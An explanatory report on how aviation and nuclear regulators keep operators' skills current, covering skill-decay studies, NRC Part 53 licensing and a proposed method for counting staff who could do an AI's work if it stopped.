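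Asking pilots about their skills is no substitute for testing them. Gillen (2010) reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, these pilots had overrated their own skills. In Ebbatson's sample, by contrast, 77% of pilots thought that flying an automated aircraft had made their skills worse.

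### Process operators can forget a procedure in two weeks

Few researchers seem to have measured how quickly licensed reactor operators lose a skill. The closest evidence comes from simulated process plants. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A correct start-up takes at least 13 steps, in order and at the right moments, within three or four minutes. Operators rarely start up a real plant, so they are likely to forget how.

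The students trained for two hours and had to reach a minimum output without help. About two weeks later they tried again. In between, some had half an hour of refresher training and some had none. In one refresher, students practised the start-up four times with the manual. In another, they took a single test under pressure, in which they had to start the plant to save a town's water supply. The table shows each group's average output when it returned, as a share of its output after training.

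| Start-up task | No refresher | Practice with the manual | One test without the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 25% | 63% | 37% |
| Later steps depend on plant conditions | 5% | 28% | 39% |
| Two sequences at the same time | 9% | 68% | 33% |

In the simplest version, output from students with no refresher fell from 337 litres to 83. That drop overstates how much they forgot, because Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts after training with the first attempt on return. They measured every group this way, so the differences between groups are fairer evidence than the size of any one drop. Those differences were clear for the first and third tasks. For the second, the three refreshers taken together did not raise output significantly, although the groups still varied a lot.

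Another group of students rehearsed on a screen, filling in missing steps, putting steps in order and looking for mistakes in a procedure, without running the plant. When they returned, they produced an average of 0.6 litres on the task with changing conditions, compared with 160 litres for the students who had taken the practical test. Someone could therefore pass a written examination on a procedure and still be unable to carry it out in time, which is a good reason to give reactor operators an operating test as well as a written one.

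Students with two hours' training will forget faster than operators who have run a plant for years, so Frank and Kluge's results are better evidence about what kind of refresher works than about how often an operator needs one.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *What should I do now?* reports two field studies from the chemical industry, which included 24 trainee technicians who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. Afterwards, they made fewer errors and responded faster. The industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to aviation's, so technicians may go years without having to show that they can still handle an emergency.

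### Do the legal intervals come from this evidence?

The intervals fit the evidence only loosely. Casner and colleagues think the American rules for private pilots reflect the lesson of the early research. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but after six months she may no longer fly on instruments, which demands more of the skills that fade. A shorter limit for instrument flying is sensible, but regulators could not have used an experiment that tested people once, after four months, to choose six months over five or eight.

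The case that the limits follow convention rather than measured skill decay is stronger for the 90-day, quarterly and 24-month limits. Pilots and reactor operators do very different work, yet both have to show recent practice about once every calendar quarter. The pilot's limit is the same whether she lands an airliner by hand in gusts or it lands itself. Both sets of rules require practice with failed instruments or automation only every two years, whereas rules based on measured decay would probably require practice in diagnosing a failed instrument more often than practice in landing.

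The calendar-based rules also allow gaps that no theory of memory would justify. For example, an active operator can go nearly six months between shifts. The FAA objected that a monthly quota of hand-flying would need scientific support, and the same objection could be made to the 90-day rule.

A recency limit can be useful without matching a decay curve. Regulators also have to consider how bad a mistake would be, what practice costs and whether an inspector can check the record. A three-month limit is easy to check and short enough to stop anyone going a year without doing the job. But a person's skill does not drop noticeably on the day they pass the limit.

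### What the pandemic showed

In 2020 regulators had to relax the limits at short notice. EASA's guidelines let national authorities exempt pilots from the 90-day rule, the FAA gave airlines temporary relief from some deadlines, and the NRC let plant owners apply for more time to complete requalification. Thousands of pilots flew rarely or not at all for months. If the 90-day limit marks a real drop in skill, pilots who flew under an extension should have done noticeably worse.

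There were some warning signs. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) reported that the rate of unstable approaches more than doubled in the spring of 2020. In an unstable approach, an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up close to the runway. In reports to NASA, pilots also blamed mistakes on having flown so little.

But flying conditions had changed too. With so little traffic, controllers could offer shortcuts that left crews less distance to slow down and descend. Aircraft were unusually light, procedures at half-closed airports kept changing, and pilots had many other worries. Even pilots who had flown every week might have made more unstable approaches in those conditions. The rise is consistent with skill decay, but the overall rate can't be used to work out how much of the rise was due to decay.

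Many returning pilots had to requalify in a simulator, where an instructor watched them fly after a gap of known length. An airline that had scored the first attempt, before any coaching, could have plotted skill against weeks away and seen whether the rate of decline changed at 90 days. No regulator appears to have published such an analysis. Regulators mainly learned that they could extend the limits for a while without an obvious run of accidents. This is weak evidence that the extensions were safe, because there were far fewer flights and accidents are rare at any time.

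The nuclear extensions tested something different, because reactors kept running and operators kept working shifts while training sessions and examinations were delayed. Operators kept practising the routine work that the quarterly rule covers but missed rehearsal for emergencies. Only a comparison of late test results with punctual ones could have measured the effect of that missed rehearsal.

### Familiar emergencies and surprising ones

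Even if the intervals were exactly right, how well the rules work would still depend on whether the tests measure the ability someone needs in a real emergency.

For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies in the form that pilots practise in training. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

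The same pilots flew both versions, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. They knew what to do once they knew which emergency they had. In training, pilots usually know what is coming and when, so they get little practice at recognising an emergency, which is the first step in a real one. Geven thought people need to learn these recognition skills.

The 2014 experiment had a similar result. Seven of its 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The Air France 447 copilot's simulator practice had also differed from the failure he faced.

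Training can even widen the gap between the simulator and the aircraft. *Negative transfer of training*, a study of stall recovery for the FAA, identifies a possible hazard when the stalls that pilots enter at their own pace in a simulator differ too much from the stalls that surprise them in flight.

The operators' test partly addresses this problem, because the usual method fails in some of its walkthrough tasks. The pilots' standard check has a fixed list of events, so an experienced captain will have a good idea of what is on it. Standard events do give every candidate the same difficulty and the examiner a clear pass mark. An airline that surprised each pilot with different events would learn more about recognition but would find it harder to compare pilots.

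Nobody has shown how well either test predicts performance in a real emergency. Researchers would need to compare many people's test results with how well they later handled emergencies, which are too rare for such a study. Evidence about whether the tests work therefore has to come from other simulators.

### What a high pass rate can mean

The pilots in Ebbatson's experiment had just taken a licence check, and none had failed. The same examiner then watched them fly the one-engine approach and rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15. So the examiners could see the difference in skill, but the licence check did not record it because everyone who reached the minimum got the same result.

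This may be partly because the experimental exercise was harder than the check. Either way, an airline with a 100% pass rate had a group of pilots who flew markedly less well by hand, and the airline could not have identified them from its pass records.

The NRC does not seem to publish a national pass rate for operators' requalification tests. The closest long-run figures come from its evaluations of whole training programmes before 1994, in which the pass rate rose from 87% to 95%. The NRC took this as a sign that training had improved. It probably had, but plant owners also had several years to learn what the examiners looked for, which would have raised the pass rate too.

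Two plants with the same pass rate can have very different numbers of operators who would mishandle an unfamiliar emergency. In a hypothetical example, each plant has 100 operators, and 98 pass the annual test. At the first plant, only two operators would mishandle such an emergency, and both fail the test. At the second, 15 would mishandle it, but the test consists of events that everyone has just rehearsed, so only the two who are weak even at those fail.

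To tell them apart, an inspector would want to know how many operators passed at the first attempt, how recently they had studied the same events, whether the examiner works for the organisation that needs the operators to pass, and whether a strong crew could have made up for a weak member. NRC inspectors check several of these every two years. But only a high failure rate automatically counts against a plant, and ten years without a failure does not by itself trigger an inquiry.

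A low pass rate is also ambiguous, because it might come from weak operators or from an owner who sets demanding tests to find weaknesses early. If regulators or managers punish every failure, owners have a reason to make the test easier, which would raise the pass rate but make it less informative.

### Cheating at Charleston

People can also pass by cheating. In February 2014 the US Navy announced that it was investigating about 30 senior enlisted sailors for sharing answers to a written qualification exam. They were instructors at the Nuclear Power Training Unit in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run ships' reactors, and they needed the qualification to supervise work on the training reactors. By August the Navy had decided to expel at least 34 sailors, and it said the cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

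The investigation began because a sailor reported that someone had offered him the answers. The test results had not revealed the cheating. A copied answer sheet produces high scores and few failures, as good training does, so for seven years the records looked like those of a successful unit.

The case shows that a certificate can overstate what its holder knows, but not by how much. Some of these sailors may have known the material and copied answers to save time, and they had passed other examinations earlier in their careers. The Navy runs its reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, so the case is not evidence that civilian operators cheat at a similar rate.

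Written examinations are particularly easy to compromise, because one person can pass on the answers in seconds. In a simulator, an operator has to perform the task in front of an examiner, so knowing the scenario in advance helps only if he can carry it out. But advance knowledge still removes the surprise, and in Casner's experiment performance was faultless when the event was expected and poor when it was a surprise. A crew that hears which failure its colleagues faced can therefore pass within the rules without having to recognise the failure unaided.

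## What happens to operator licensing when a plant is safe without its operators?

If the owner of a new plant can show the NRC that the design will limit accidents without human help, the plant's operators hold a general licence that comes with the job instead of individual licences. The owner proposes how often to test them. The operators must still train, pass examinations and be able to shut the reactor down immediately.

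These rules are in Part 53 of Title 10, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The NRC published the final version on 30 March 2026. Congress had told the agency in 2019 to write rules that would suit any reactor technology, because the existing ones had developed around large water-cooled plants. Part 53 is optional, and plants licensed under the older rules keep the Part 55 duties described earlier.

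### Plants that need their operators and plants that do not

Part 53 calls a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if it can limit the consequences of an accident without human help. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The NRC decides which label applies when it approves the operating licence, and treats a plant as interaction-dependent unless it finds that the plant meets all five criteria in § 53.800. The owner therefore has to prove that the plant doesn't need people to limit an accident's consequences before the lighter rules apply.

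The criteria depend on what the safety analysis "credits". An analysis credits an action when it counts on that action to reach an acceptable result. Operators may do many useful things in an emergency that the analysis does not credit. In plain words, the criteria are:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety limits for accidents without crediting anything a person does to limit them.
2. The risk assessment, which works through possible events from the expected to the very rare, shows acceptable results for each without human action.
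3. The written allocation of functions shows that no function needed for safety relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds using only features that a credible human mistake cannot disable, and that nobody would have to work by hand if equipment failed.
5. People are not needed for any important action even as a backup layer of protection.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for conventional designs to meet. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators were able to cut back the flow from the automatic emergency pumps. A plant that depended on those pumps for safety would fail the criterion even if its safety analysis credited no operator action. To pass, it would need either cooling that relies only on natural physical processes or protection that stops people from defeating the cooling.

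Suppose a small reactor loses its heat to air rising naturally through a duct. If the safety analysis assumes somebody will clear debris from the duct within three days of a storm, the plant is interaction-dependent, because it relies on a human action, however slow and simple. If the duct cannot become blocked but has a damper that a technician might leave closed after maintenance, the plant fails the requirement on human error. If the designer removes the damper, or adds a device that prevents the reactor from running while the damper is closed, the plant might qualify.

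### Writing down who does what

The third criterion relies on the function allocation, a document that every Part 53 applicant must produce. Under § 53.730(d), the applicant first analyses what the plant must do to stay safe and how the design achieves it. The applicant then assigns each safety function to one or more of human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features and inherent characteristics.

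An active feature, such as a pump, needs power or a signal to work. A passive feature, such as a tank that drains by gravity, needs neither once it has started. An inherent characteristic is a property of the materials or the layout. For example, some fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which slows the chain reaction. The table shows a possible allocation for two invented plants.

| Safety function | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
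|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | Automation inserts the control rods, and an operator does so if it fails | Rods fall by gravity, and the fuel's own properties limit the power if they stick |
| Remove heat after shutdown | Pumps start automatically, and operators switch to another water source after eight hours | Air circulates naturally for as long as necessary |
| Contain radioactive material | Valves close automatically, and an operator closes any that stick | Coated fuel particles and a sealed vessel |

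In the first plant, each entry for an operator is a task that people must be able to do, and the heat-removal task also has a time limit. Training staff can turn these entries into exercises and tests. The second plant has no such entries, so its training can concentrate on running the plant, recognising trouble and managing what happens around the reactor.

An applicant must also submit a concept of operations that sets out the roles of people and automation in normal running, emergencies, maintenance and tests. A self-reliant plant can therefore still assign people a great deal of daily work.

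### Where the plant depends on people

Operators at an interaction-dependent plant hold individual six-year licences, much as they do under Part 55, and senior operators supervise them. The largest change is in recency, because Part 53 sets no minimum number of shifts per quarter. eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* (2026) instead requires the plant owner to write a proficiency programme and have the NRC approve it. The programme must ensure that operators "actively perform" their functions as needed to stay proficient in shift duties and familiar with the state of the plant, and must set out how an operator who has not stayed proficient will return to duty.

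The operator who lost his active licence by being one shift short might keep it under such a programme, or the programme might require more of him. An owner could propose fewer shifts for a plant that rarely changes power, or extra ones around each startup. Unlike the fixed count, this allows the requirement to fit the work. But an outsider would have to read that plant's programme to tell whether an operator is current. Pilots trained under different AQPs are hard to compare for the same reason.

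Part 53's testing rules are looser than Part 55's in that they don't prescribe a separate operating test every year. Each operator must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. The owner proposes the methods and pass marks, and the NRC approves them. Part 53 is stricter about timing, because § 53.780 as worded does not let the gap between examinations run slightly over 24 months, which Part 55 allows.

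An operator who fails or misses the examination must stop licensed work until completing any necessary retraining and passing the examination. The owner must promptly send the NRC a summary of every operator's results.

### Where it does not

At a self-reliant plant, nobody applies to the NRC for an operator's licence. Section 53.810 grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve working the controls, as long as they obey its conditions. The licence ends when they leave that job. A licence that everyone in the job receives does little to select people, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to license the people who operate reactors, even reactors that they could not make unsafe. The Act also calls for uniform licensing conditions within each class of plant, which helps explain why Part 53 defines its two kinds of plant as classes.

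The plant owner must have NRC-approved training, examination and proficiency programmes, and operators, including new hires, must comply with them to be qualified for the post. The training must follow the systems approach and include working the controls of the plant or a simulator. The owner proposes "an appropriate periodicity" for the requalification examination, so the interval could be longer or shorter than 24 months. Anyone who fails it must stop work until they pass a retake.

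The proficiency rule is also less strict. It calls for a programme "to allow" these operators to maintain their proficiency, with the expectation that owners may use simulators for this, as airlines may for landings.

| | Part 55 | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, six years | Individual, six years | General, for as long as the person holds the job |
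| Recency | Fixed number of shifts each quarter | NRC-approved programme that ensures operators actively do the work | NRC-approved programme that allows operators to stay proficient |
| Regular tests | Operating test every year, written examination in each programme of up to 24 months | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Complete examination at an interval the owner proposes |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None required by the operator rules, though drug, alcohol and fitness rules apply |
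| What the NRC learns about individuals | Inspectors collect test results every year | Owner sends a summary of each person's results | Owner sends a list of names every year |

The yearly list includes everyone who has joined or left since the previous list, so the NRC can tell who has held a general licence. The list does not show who passed at the first attempt or when anyone last worked the controls. Inspectors can find the test results in the owner's records. The owner must keep the test papers, answers and grading for as long as the person works there.

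In all three columns, the duty to keep up a skill follows from the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. The more the safety case relies on people, the more the NRC requires evidence that each of them can still act. An owner cannot qualify for the lighter rules by showing that its automation has never failed, because the criteria concern what would happen if equipment failed and nobody stepped in.

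### What people must still do

Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed, even where the analysis shows that the reactor would be safe without them. Part 53 refers to the operators' "location" rather than to a control room, so an owner could propose stationing them outside one.

At a self-reliant plant, operators also need training to judge whether safety equipment is fit for use, control maintenance, interpret reactor data, evaluate emergencies, send out repair crews, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. One of them, with no other duties at the time, must directly supervise changes to the core, except at plants that refuel while running. If an emergency requires a step that breaks the plant's licence conditions, and no permitted step would protect the public equally well, a licensed operator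 must approve it first.

Designers must also give these people good information. Part 53 requires instruments at every plant to show directly whether important equipment is working. One of its examples is the position of a relief valve, which the operators at Three Mile Island misjudged.

Some decisions no longer require a person. Part 53 permits both kinds of plant to use load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand on the grid. An operator, an automated control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than usual must be able to refuse a demand that could threaten safety.

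### How many people the plant needs

The older rules fix the number of licensed people on each shift. Part 53 replaces those numbers with a staffing plan that the owner writes and the NRC approves with the plant's licence. The owner must then maintain the staffing in the plan, and formal controls apply to later changes.

The staffing plan for an interaction-dependent plant must explain why the proposed number of operators and senior operators is enough to maintain the safety functions in every mode of operation, and must support this with analyses of how people perform the work. A self-reliant plant needs only enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continuously and to ensure that someone is always responsible. Plans for both kinds of plant must also cover support such as maintenance, radiation protection, security and firefighting.

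If the NRC approved a plan with one operator on duty at a self-reliant plant, 12-hour shifts would make 182 operator shifts in a 91-day quarter, compared with 728 at a conventional single-reactor plant. Five people could cover them at about 36 shifts each. Each would get as much practice watching the plant as an operator does today, but the site would have five such people instead of the conventional plant's twenty. If the safety case later turned out to be wrong, the owner would have far fewer trained people to call on.

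Part 53 requires every staffing plan to explain how operators can reach someone with engineering expertise, in all plant conditions, if they meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. The adviser must know the plant and have a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. These requirements apply even to plants that need no human action for any analysed event.

### Is it wise to ask less of operators?

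One argument for relaxing the licensing and staffing rules is that if operators cannot affect the outcome of an accident, examining each of them individually costs money without making the public safer. Fixed shift counts and crew sizes are based on a large plant with one busy control room, and could rule out a small design whose main attraction is that it needs few staff. There is also a safety argument, since operators with little to do in an emergency may do the wrong thing, and a design they cannot defeat removes that danger.

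Critics question whether such plants would be safe without their operators. Before the NRC finished Part 53, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that developers were making safety claims for new reactor designs without enough operating experience to support them. He wanted the NRC to decide whether to require full-scale prototype tests before it licensed commercial versions. These claims are especially important for a self-reliant plant, because its owner uses them to justify both the design and the lighter duties of its staff.

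A risk assessment also covers only the events that its analysts thought of. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the plant's power. Operators powered their instruments with batteries taken from cars and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. Their work shows what skilled people can contribute when events go beyond the analysis. It is not a direct argument against passive designs, because a plant cooled by natural circulation might have survived the same loss of power unaided.

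The weak point in Part 53 is that training depends on the same analysis as the safety case. Under the systems approach, the owner trains people for the tasks in the job analysis. If the function allocation gives people no part in removing heat, the job analysis will probably contain little about restoring heat removal, and nobody will practise it. A mistake in the safety case would therefore leave the plant needing a human action that its staff are unprepared to take. The engineering adviser only partly covers this gap, because the adviser may know what to do but never have done it.

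Part 53 requires the owner to keep the plant within the five criteria for as long as it operates, and to revise training based on experience. These duties help guard against slow changes, such as a replacement valve that needs resetting by hand, but are less useful against an error that has been in the analysis from the start. An owner could guard against such an error by having operators practise a few uncredited actions anyway. The rule does not require this, but it would cost little compared with individual licensing.

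### Microreactors and the proposed changes to Part 55

The NRC wants to go further for the smallest plants. On 1 May 2026 it published a proposed Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. A summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, lists six design attributes that would help determine which reactors qualify: control of the chain reaction, heat removal, retention of radioactive material, shielding, control of releases, and security built into the design. As in Part 53, the physical design would determine which rules apply.

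One route would let a developer apply at the same time for permission to build a plant and permission to operate it. The developer would have to submit the final design and the complete operational programmes at the outset, so the NRC would see how the owner meant to run the plant before it was built. The proposal does not list Part 55 among the parts it would amend, so it would not change the duties of operators at existing plants.

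A different proposal could change those duties. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a February 2026 presentation, lists a revision of Part 55 within a wider package on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. The agency expected to publish the package in April. A package that appears to be the same one came out in September under docket NRC-2025-1138, and it would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

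*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), an article on an industrial security news site, reports that one of the overhaul's ten main changes would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". That phrase could mean anything from easier entry requirements for new operators to a replacement for the quarterly shift count, so we can't predict from it that Part 55 will come to resemble Part 53. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the whole package would keep strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints.

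Both proposals carry out Executive Order 14300, a 2025 presidential order that requires the NRC to overhaul its rules and issue final versions by 23 November 2026. The public had only 30 days from publication to comment on the September package, which would change ten areas of regulation, some of them affecting every operating reactor in the country. A proposed rule has no legal force, so operators must keep meeting the existing shift and testing requirements until a final rule replaces them.

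The NRC has meanwhile changed its operator examinations without waiting for new rules. According to its February presentation, it has folded the test of basic reactor theory into each site's written examination, and it now ties the grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely to how much they matter for safety. A harmless slip should therefore lose an operator less credit than a dangerous error.

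### Flights with one pilot at the controls

Aviation regulators ask a similar question when they decide how many pilots an aircraft needs. In the United States, the FAA sets a minimum crew when it certifies an aircraft type, after considering the work of controlling the flight path, navigating, communicating, watching the systems and making decisions. Airlines must use at least two pilots even if the certified minimum is one.

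Some aircraft manufacturers would like fewer pilots at the controls. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would fly the takeoff and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Long-haul flights that now need three or four pilots might then need only two. "Single-pilot operations" would go further, with one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and published the results in 2025.

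The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that a flight with one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as one with two. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would sometimes need to leave the seat. The resting pilot could come back to help, but people woken suddenly are often slow and confused for some time.

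The crew of Air France 447 had only minutes to recover. The second copilot's calls to descend did not save them, but a lone pilot would have had no such warning.

EASA's conclusion concerns current cockpits. A future aircraft might detect that its pilot was unconscious, fly itself safely and land. Its manufacturer would still find it harder to show that the design was safe than the designer of a self-reliant reactor would, because the automation would have to keep working until the aircraft landed. A cockpit that needed only one pilot in the cruise would still need two for takeoff and landing, so both would have to maintain their recency.

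## How would an organisation count the staff able to do what its AI now does?

An organisation would list the functions its AI performs, decide how many people each would need without the AI, and count the people who are certified, current and available. Each function's coverage is the number of those people divided by the number needed. The organisation would count each person only once. It would report the lowest coverage of any function rather than the average, because spare claims handlers cannot fill in for missing fraud reviewers.

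This measure is built from the aviation and nuclear rules and is not an existing standard. The recency limit and the regular test come from both industries, and the supervised return comes from the nuclear rules. Combining several departments into one figure is a new step that neither set of rules includes.

### Listing the functions and the people they need

The list should describe functions rather than job titles, because one job can include several functions that need different skills. For each function, the organisation would record what the AI does, what people still do and what could stop for a while without harm, much as the designer of a new reactor must write a function allocation. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes a similar register for financial firms that would list every AI component behind each important service. Shelby warns that such registers are often incomplete,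 because purchased software can contain AI and teams can add AI to a workflow without recording it.

The number of people needed depends on how much work must continue in an outage. Take an invented insurer whose AI decides 1,000 claims a day. A person takes 18 minutes to decide a claim and has seven and a half working hours, so one person can decide 25 a day. The insurer would need 40 people to match the AI. But if only 250 of the daily claims are urgent, it needs ten:

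people needed = urgent cases per day × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per person per day

The insurer should decide which claims can wait before it counts its handlers. Otherwise it could always reach full coverage by calling more claims non-urgent. UK regulators make financial firms set a suitable limit, called an "impact tolerance", which is the most disruption to a service that the firm can accept. If a function runs day and night, the organisation also has to count the full roster needed to cover every shift, as a reactor plant does, and not just the positions filled at any one time.

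### Who counts as able to do the work?

Each function needs a task standard, a recency interval and a test. For claims, the standard might be to make 25 decisions, a full day's work, without the AI and with no serious error and at most two minor ones. The recency rule might require 100 unaided decisions in the past 90 days, or about four days' work. An examiner who does not depend on the team's results would run the test once a year.

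Approving the AI's recommendations should not count as unaided work. A handler who approves 200 of them is in much the same position as a pilot who monitors 200 automatic landings. To earn credit for a case, the handler should record a decision before seeing the AI's. In fraud review, a case count could also mislead, because most payments are genuine and a reviewer might go weeks without seeing a fraudulent one. The insurer could plant known frauds among the practice cases and require each reviewer to assess a minimum number of them.

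For each person and function, the record would contain:

- the date of the original certificate;
- the number of unaided cases in the past 90 days;
- the date and result of the last test without the AI;
- whether the person still has the system access and signing authority to do the work;
- whether they could start by the next working day.

The last two entries matter because a current, skilled person may be on leave, have moved to a job that the organisation cannot interrupt, or have lost access to the old software.

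No evidence shows that 90 days is the right interval for insurance claims, and little supports it for landings. The insurer could start with 90 days and then compare people's test scores with the time since they last worked unaided. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest a more careful version, in which an organisation would test the same people repeatedly, record their actual practice and training, and use all of this to estimate how much skill people retain over each period.

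The practice requirement may also have to rise as the AI improves. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models workers who learn only from cases in which the AI fails. The rarer those failures become, the larger the share of all cases people must work through to keep their skill constant. In his examples, they must work through 75% of cases if the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% if it fails 10% of the time. Few employers would accept such quotas, which would cancel most of the benefit of the AI, and planted errors can supply failures with much less effort. But if people do learn mainly from an AI's mistakes, a quota that was enough for one system may be too low for a more accurate successor.

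### Three departments and sixteen people

Suppose the insurer's AI handles payments, fraud review and claims, which would need six, four and ten people respectively without it. The insurer's staff hold 35 certificates, of which 19 are current, and everyone with a current certificate is available. The three people current in fraud review are among the seven current in payments.

| | Payments | Fraud review | Claims | Total |
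|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed without AI | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Certificates held | 12 | 8 | 15 | 35 (175%) |
| Current certificates | 7 | 3 | 9 | 19 (95%) |
| People, each assigned to one function | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 (80%) |
| Coverage after assignment | 67% | 75% | 90% | Lowest: 67% |

The insurer could fill at most 80% of the posts, because its 19 current certificates belong to only 16 people, three of whom hold two each. A manager who counted current certificates instead of people would report 95% and think the insurer had nearly enough staff. Counting all certificates, current or not, would give 175% and suggest that it had people to spare.

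To find the weakest function, the insurer has to decide where those three people would work. If all three review fraud, four people remain for payments, which needs six. That gives 67% in payments and 75% in fraud review. If one of the three moves to payments, coverage there rises to 83%, but fraud review drops to 50%. The insurer should therefore keep all three in fraud review and report 67%. In general:

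coverage of a function = qualified, current and available people assigned to it ÷ people needed to run it without AI

reported coverage = the lowest coverage of any function, under the assignment that makes this lowest value as high as possible

A manager can find the best assignment by hand when there are three functions, and a short computer program could do it when there are thirty and many people hold several certificates.

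The average coverage of the three functions is 77%, which would hide the shortage in payments. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is a real example of the same problem. According to Gan and Gan, submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had to handle 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6. A combined count of reviewers and area chairs would have hidden this loss of capacity.

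Reporting the lowest value also shows which training would help. If the insurer brings one more payments specialist up to date, its reported coverage rises from 67% to 75%. If it instead certifies one of its current payments specialists in fraud review, it will have 20 current certificates for 20 posts, which would look like 100% coverage. Its reported coverage would stay at 67%, however, because it would still have the same 16 people.

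If any one of the seven people current in payments goes on leave, reported coverage falls to 50%. The insurer should therefore calculate coverage from the actual roster, including holidays, and publish the quarter's lowest daily figure alongside the usual one.

The organisation should also publish its list of functions. If it merged all three into one called "operations", it could report 80% without training anyone, although a claims handler still could not review fraud.

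### How long would it take to resume?

Coverage describes the day the AI stops, but the insurer also needs to know how soon the holders of its 16 lapsed certificates could return to work. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, notes that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself once they remove a system. It may not, because skilled staff have left and those who remain have lost unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own judgement.

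The insurer could start with the nuclear rules, which require 40 supervised hours (eCFR) and limit each supervisor to one returning colleague (NRC). A lapsed staff member could then return after one working week, provided someone current was free to supervise.

Suppose that only the three fraud reviewers hold two certificates. Payments then has five lapsed people and four current ones to supervise them, fraud review has five lapsed and three current, and claims has six lapsed and nine current. After one week, all three functions could be fully staffed. During that week, if each supervised pair does one person's work, payments would be two people short for five days and build up a backlog of ten person-days.

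This recovery depends on having supervisors. Each current person can bring back one colleague a week, so the number of current people can at most double each week. The table shows what would happen in fraud review if fewer reviewers were current when the AI stopped, assuming all eight certificate holders were still with the insurer.

| Current reviewers when the AI stops | Coverage that day | Current after one week | Current after two weeks | Time to reach the four needed |
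|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 6 | 8 | One week |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 8 | One week |
| 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 | Two weeks |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | Never by this route |

Each reviewer who lapses reduces coverage by the same amount, but the time to resume hardly changes until the last one lapses. Supervised return then becomes impossible, even though the insurer still employs eight certified people. It would have to borrow a reviewer from another firm, call back a retired one, or restart training from the beginning.

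The insurer should therefore set a minimum number of current people for each function, separate from its coverage target. The minimum should be at least two, so that one resignation cannot stop the recovery. Neither of the two should be someone another function would need in the same outage.

Forty hours of supervised work may be too little for many office jobs. A reactor operator with an inactive licence still attends training and passes tests, but a claims handler who moved to another team two years ago may have done neither. The insurer could time its first few returning staff and test them at the end of their supervised week.

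Training new people takes longer still. Gan and Gan warn that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", and calculate how large a reserve an organisation needs to last until training takes effect. In their example, an organisation loses 10% of its capability each period, and new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. To have enough capability in the last period before help arrives, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times what it needs.

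If 10% of the claims team left each month of a long outage, the insurer would need to start with 14 people to have ten in the fourth month. Its target for claims would be about 140% of the staff it needs, not 100%. The target would be lower if trainees were close to finishing or if the insurer planned to suspend some of the work.

### Spot tests with the AI off

The insurer could check that current staff are also proficient by picking some at random during the quarter and giving each a past case with a known correct answer. They would see only the information still available in an outage, without the AI's recommendation. Because the cases are old, mistakes would not affect customers. The tests should come without warning and include unusual cases, because staff, like pilots, may do well only on what they have rehearsed.

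Suppose that staff pass 18 of 20 such tests. The observed pass rate is 90%, but with so few tests, luck could have raised it. If the true rate were about 72%, staff would still pass 18 or more of 20 tests about 5% of the time, and at lower rates they would do so less often. Statisticians call 72% the one-sided 95% lower bound. The table gives the bound for some other results.

| Tests passed | Observed pass rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
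|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

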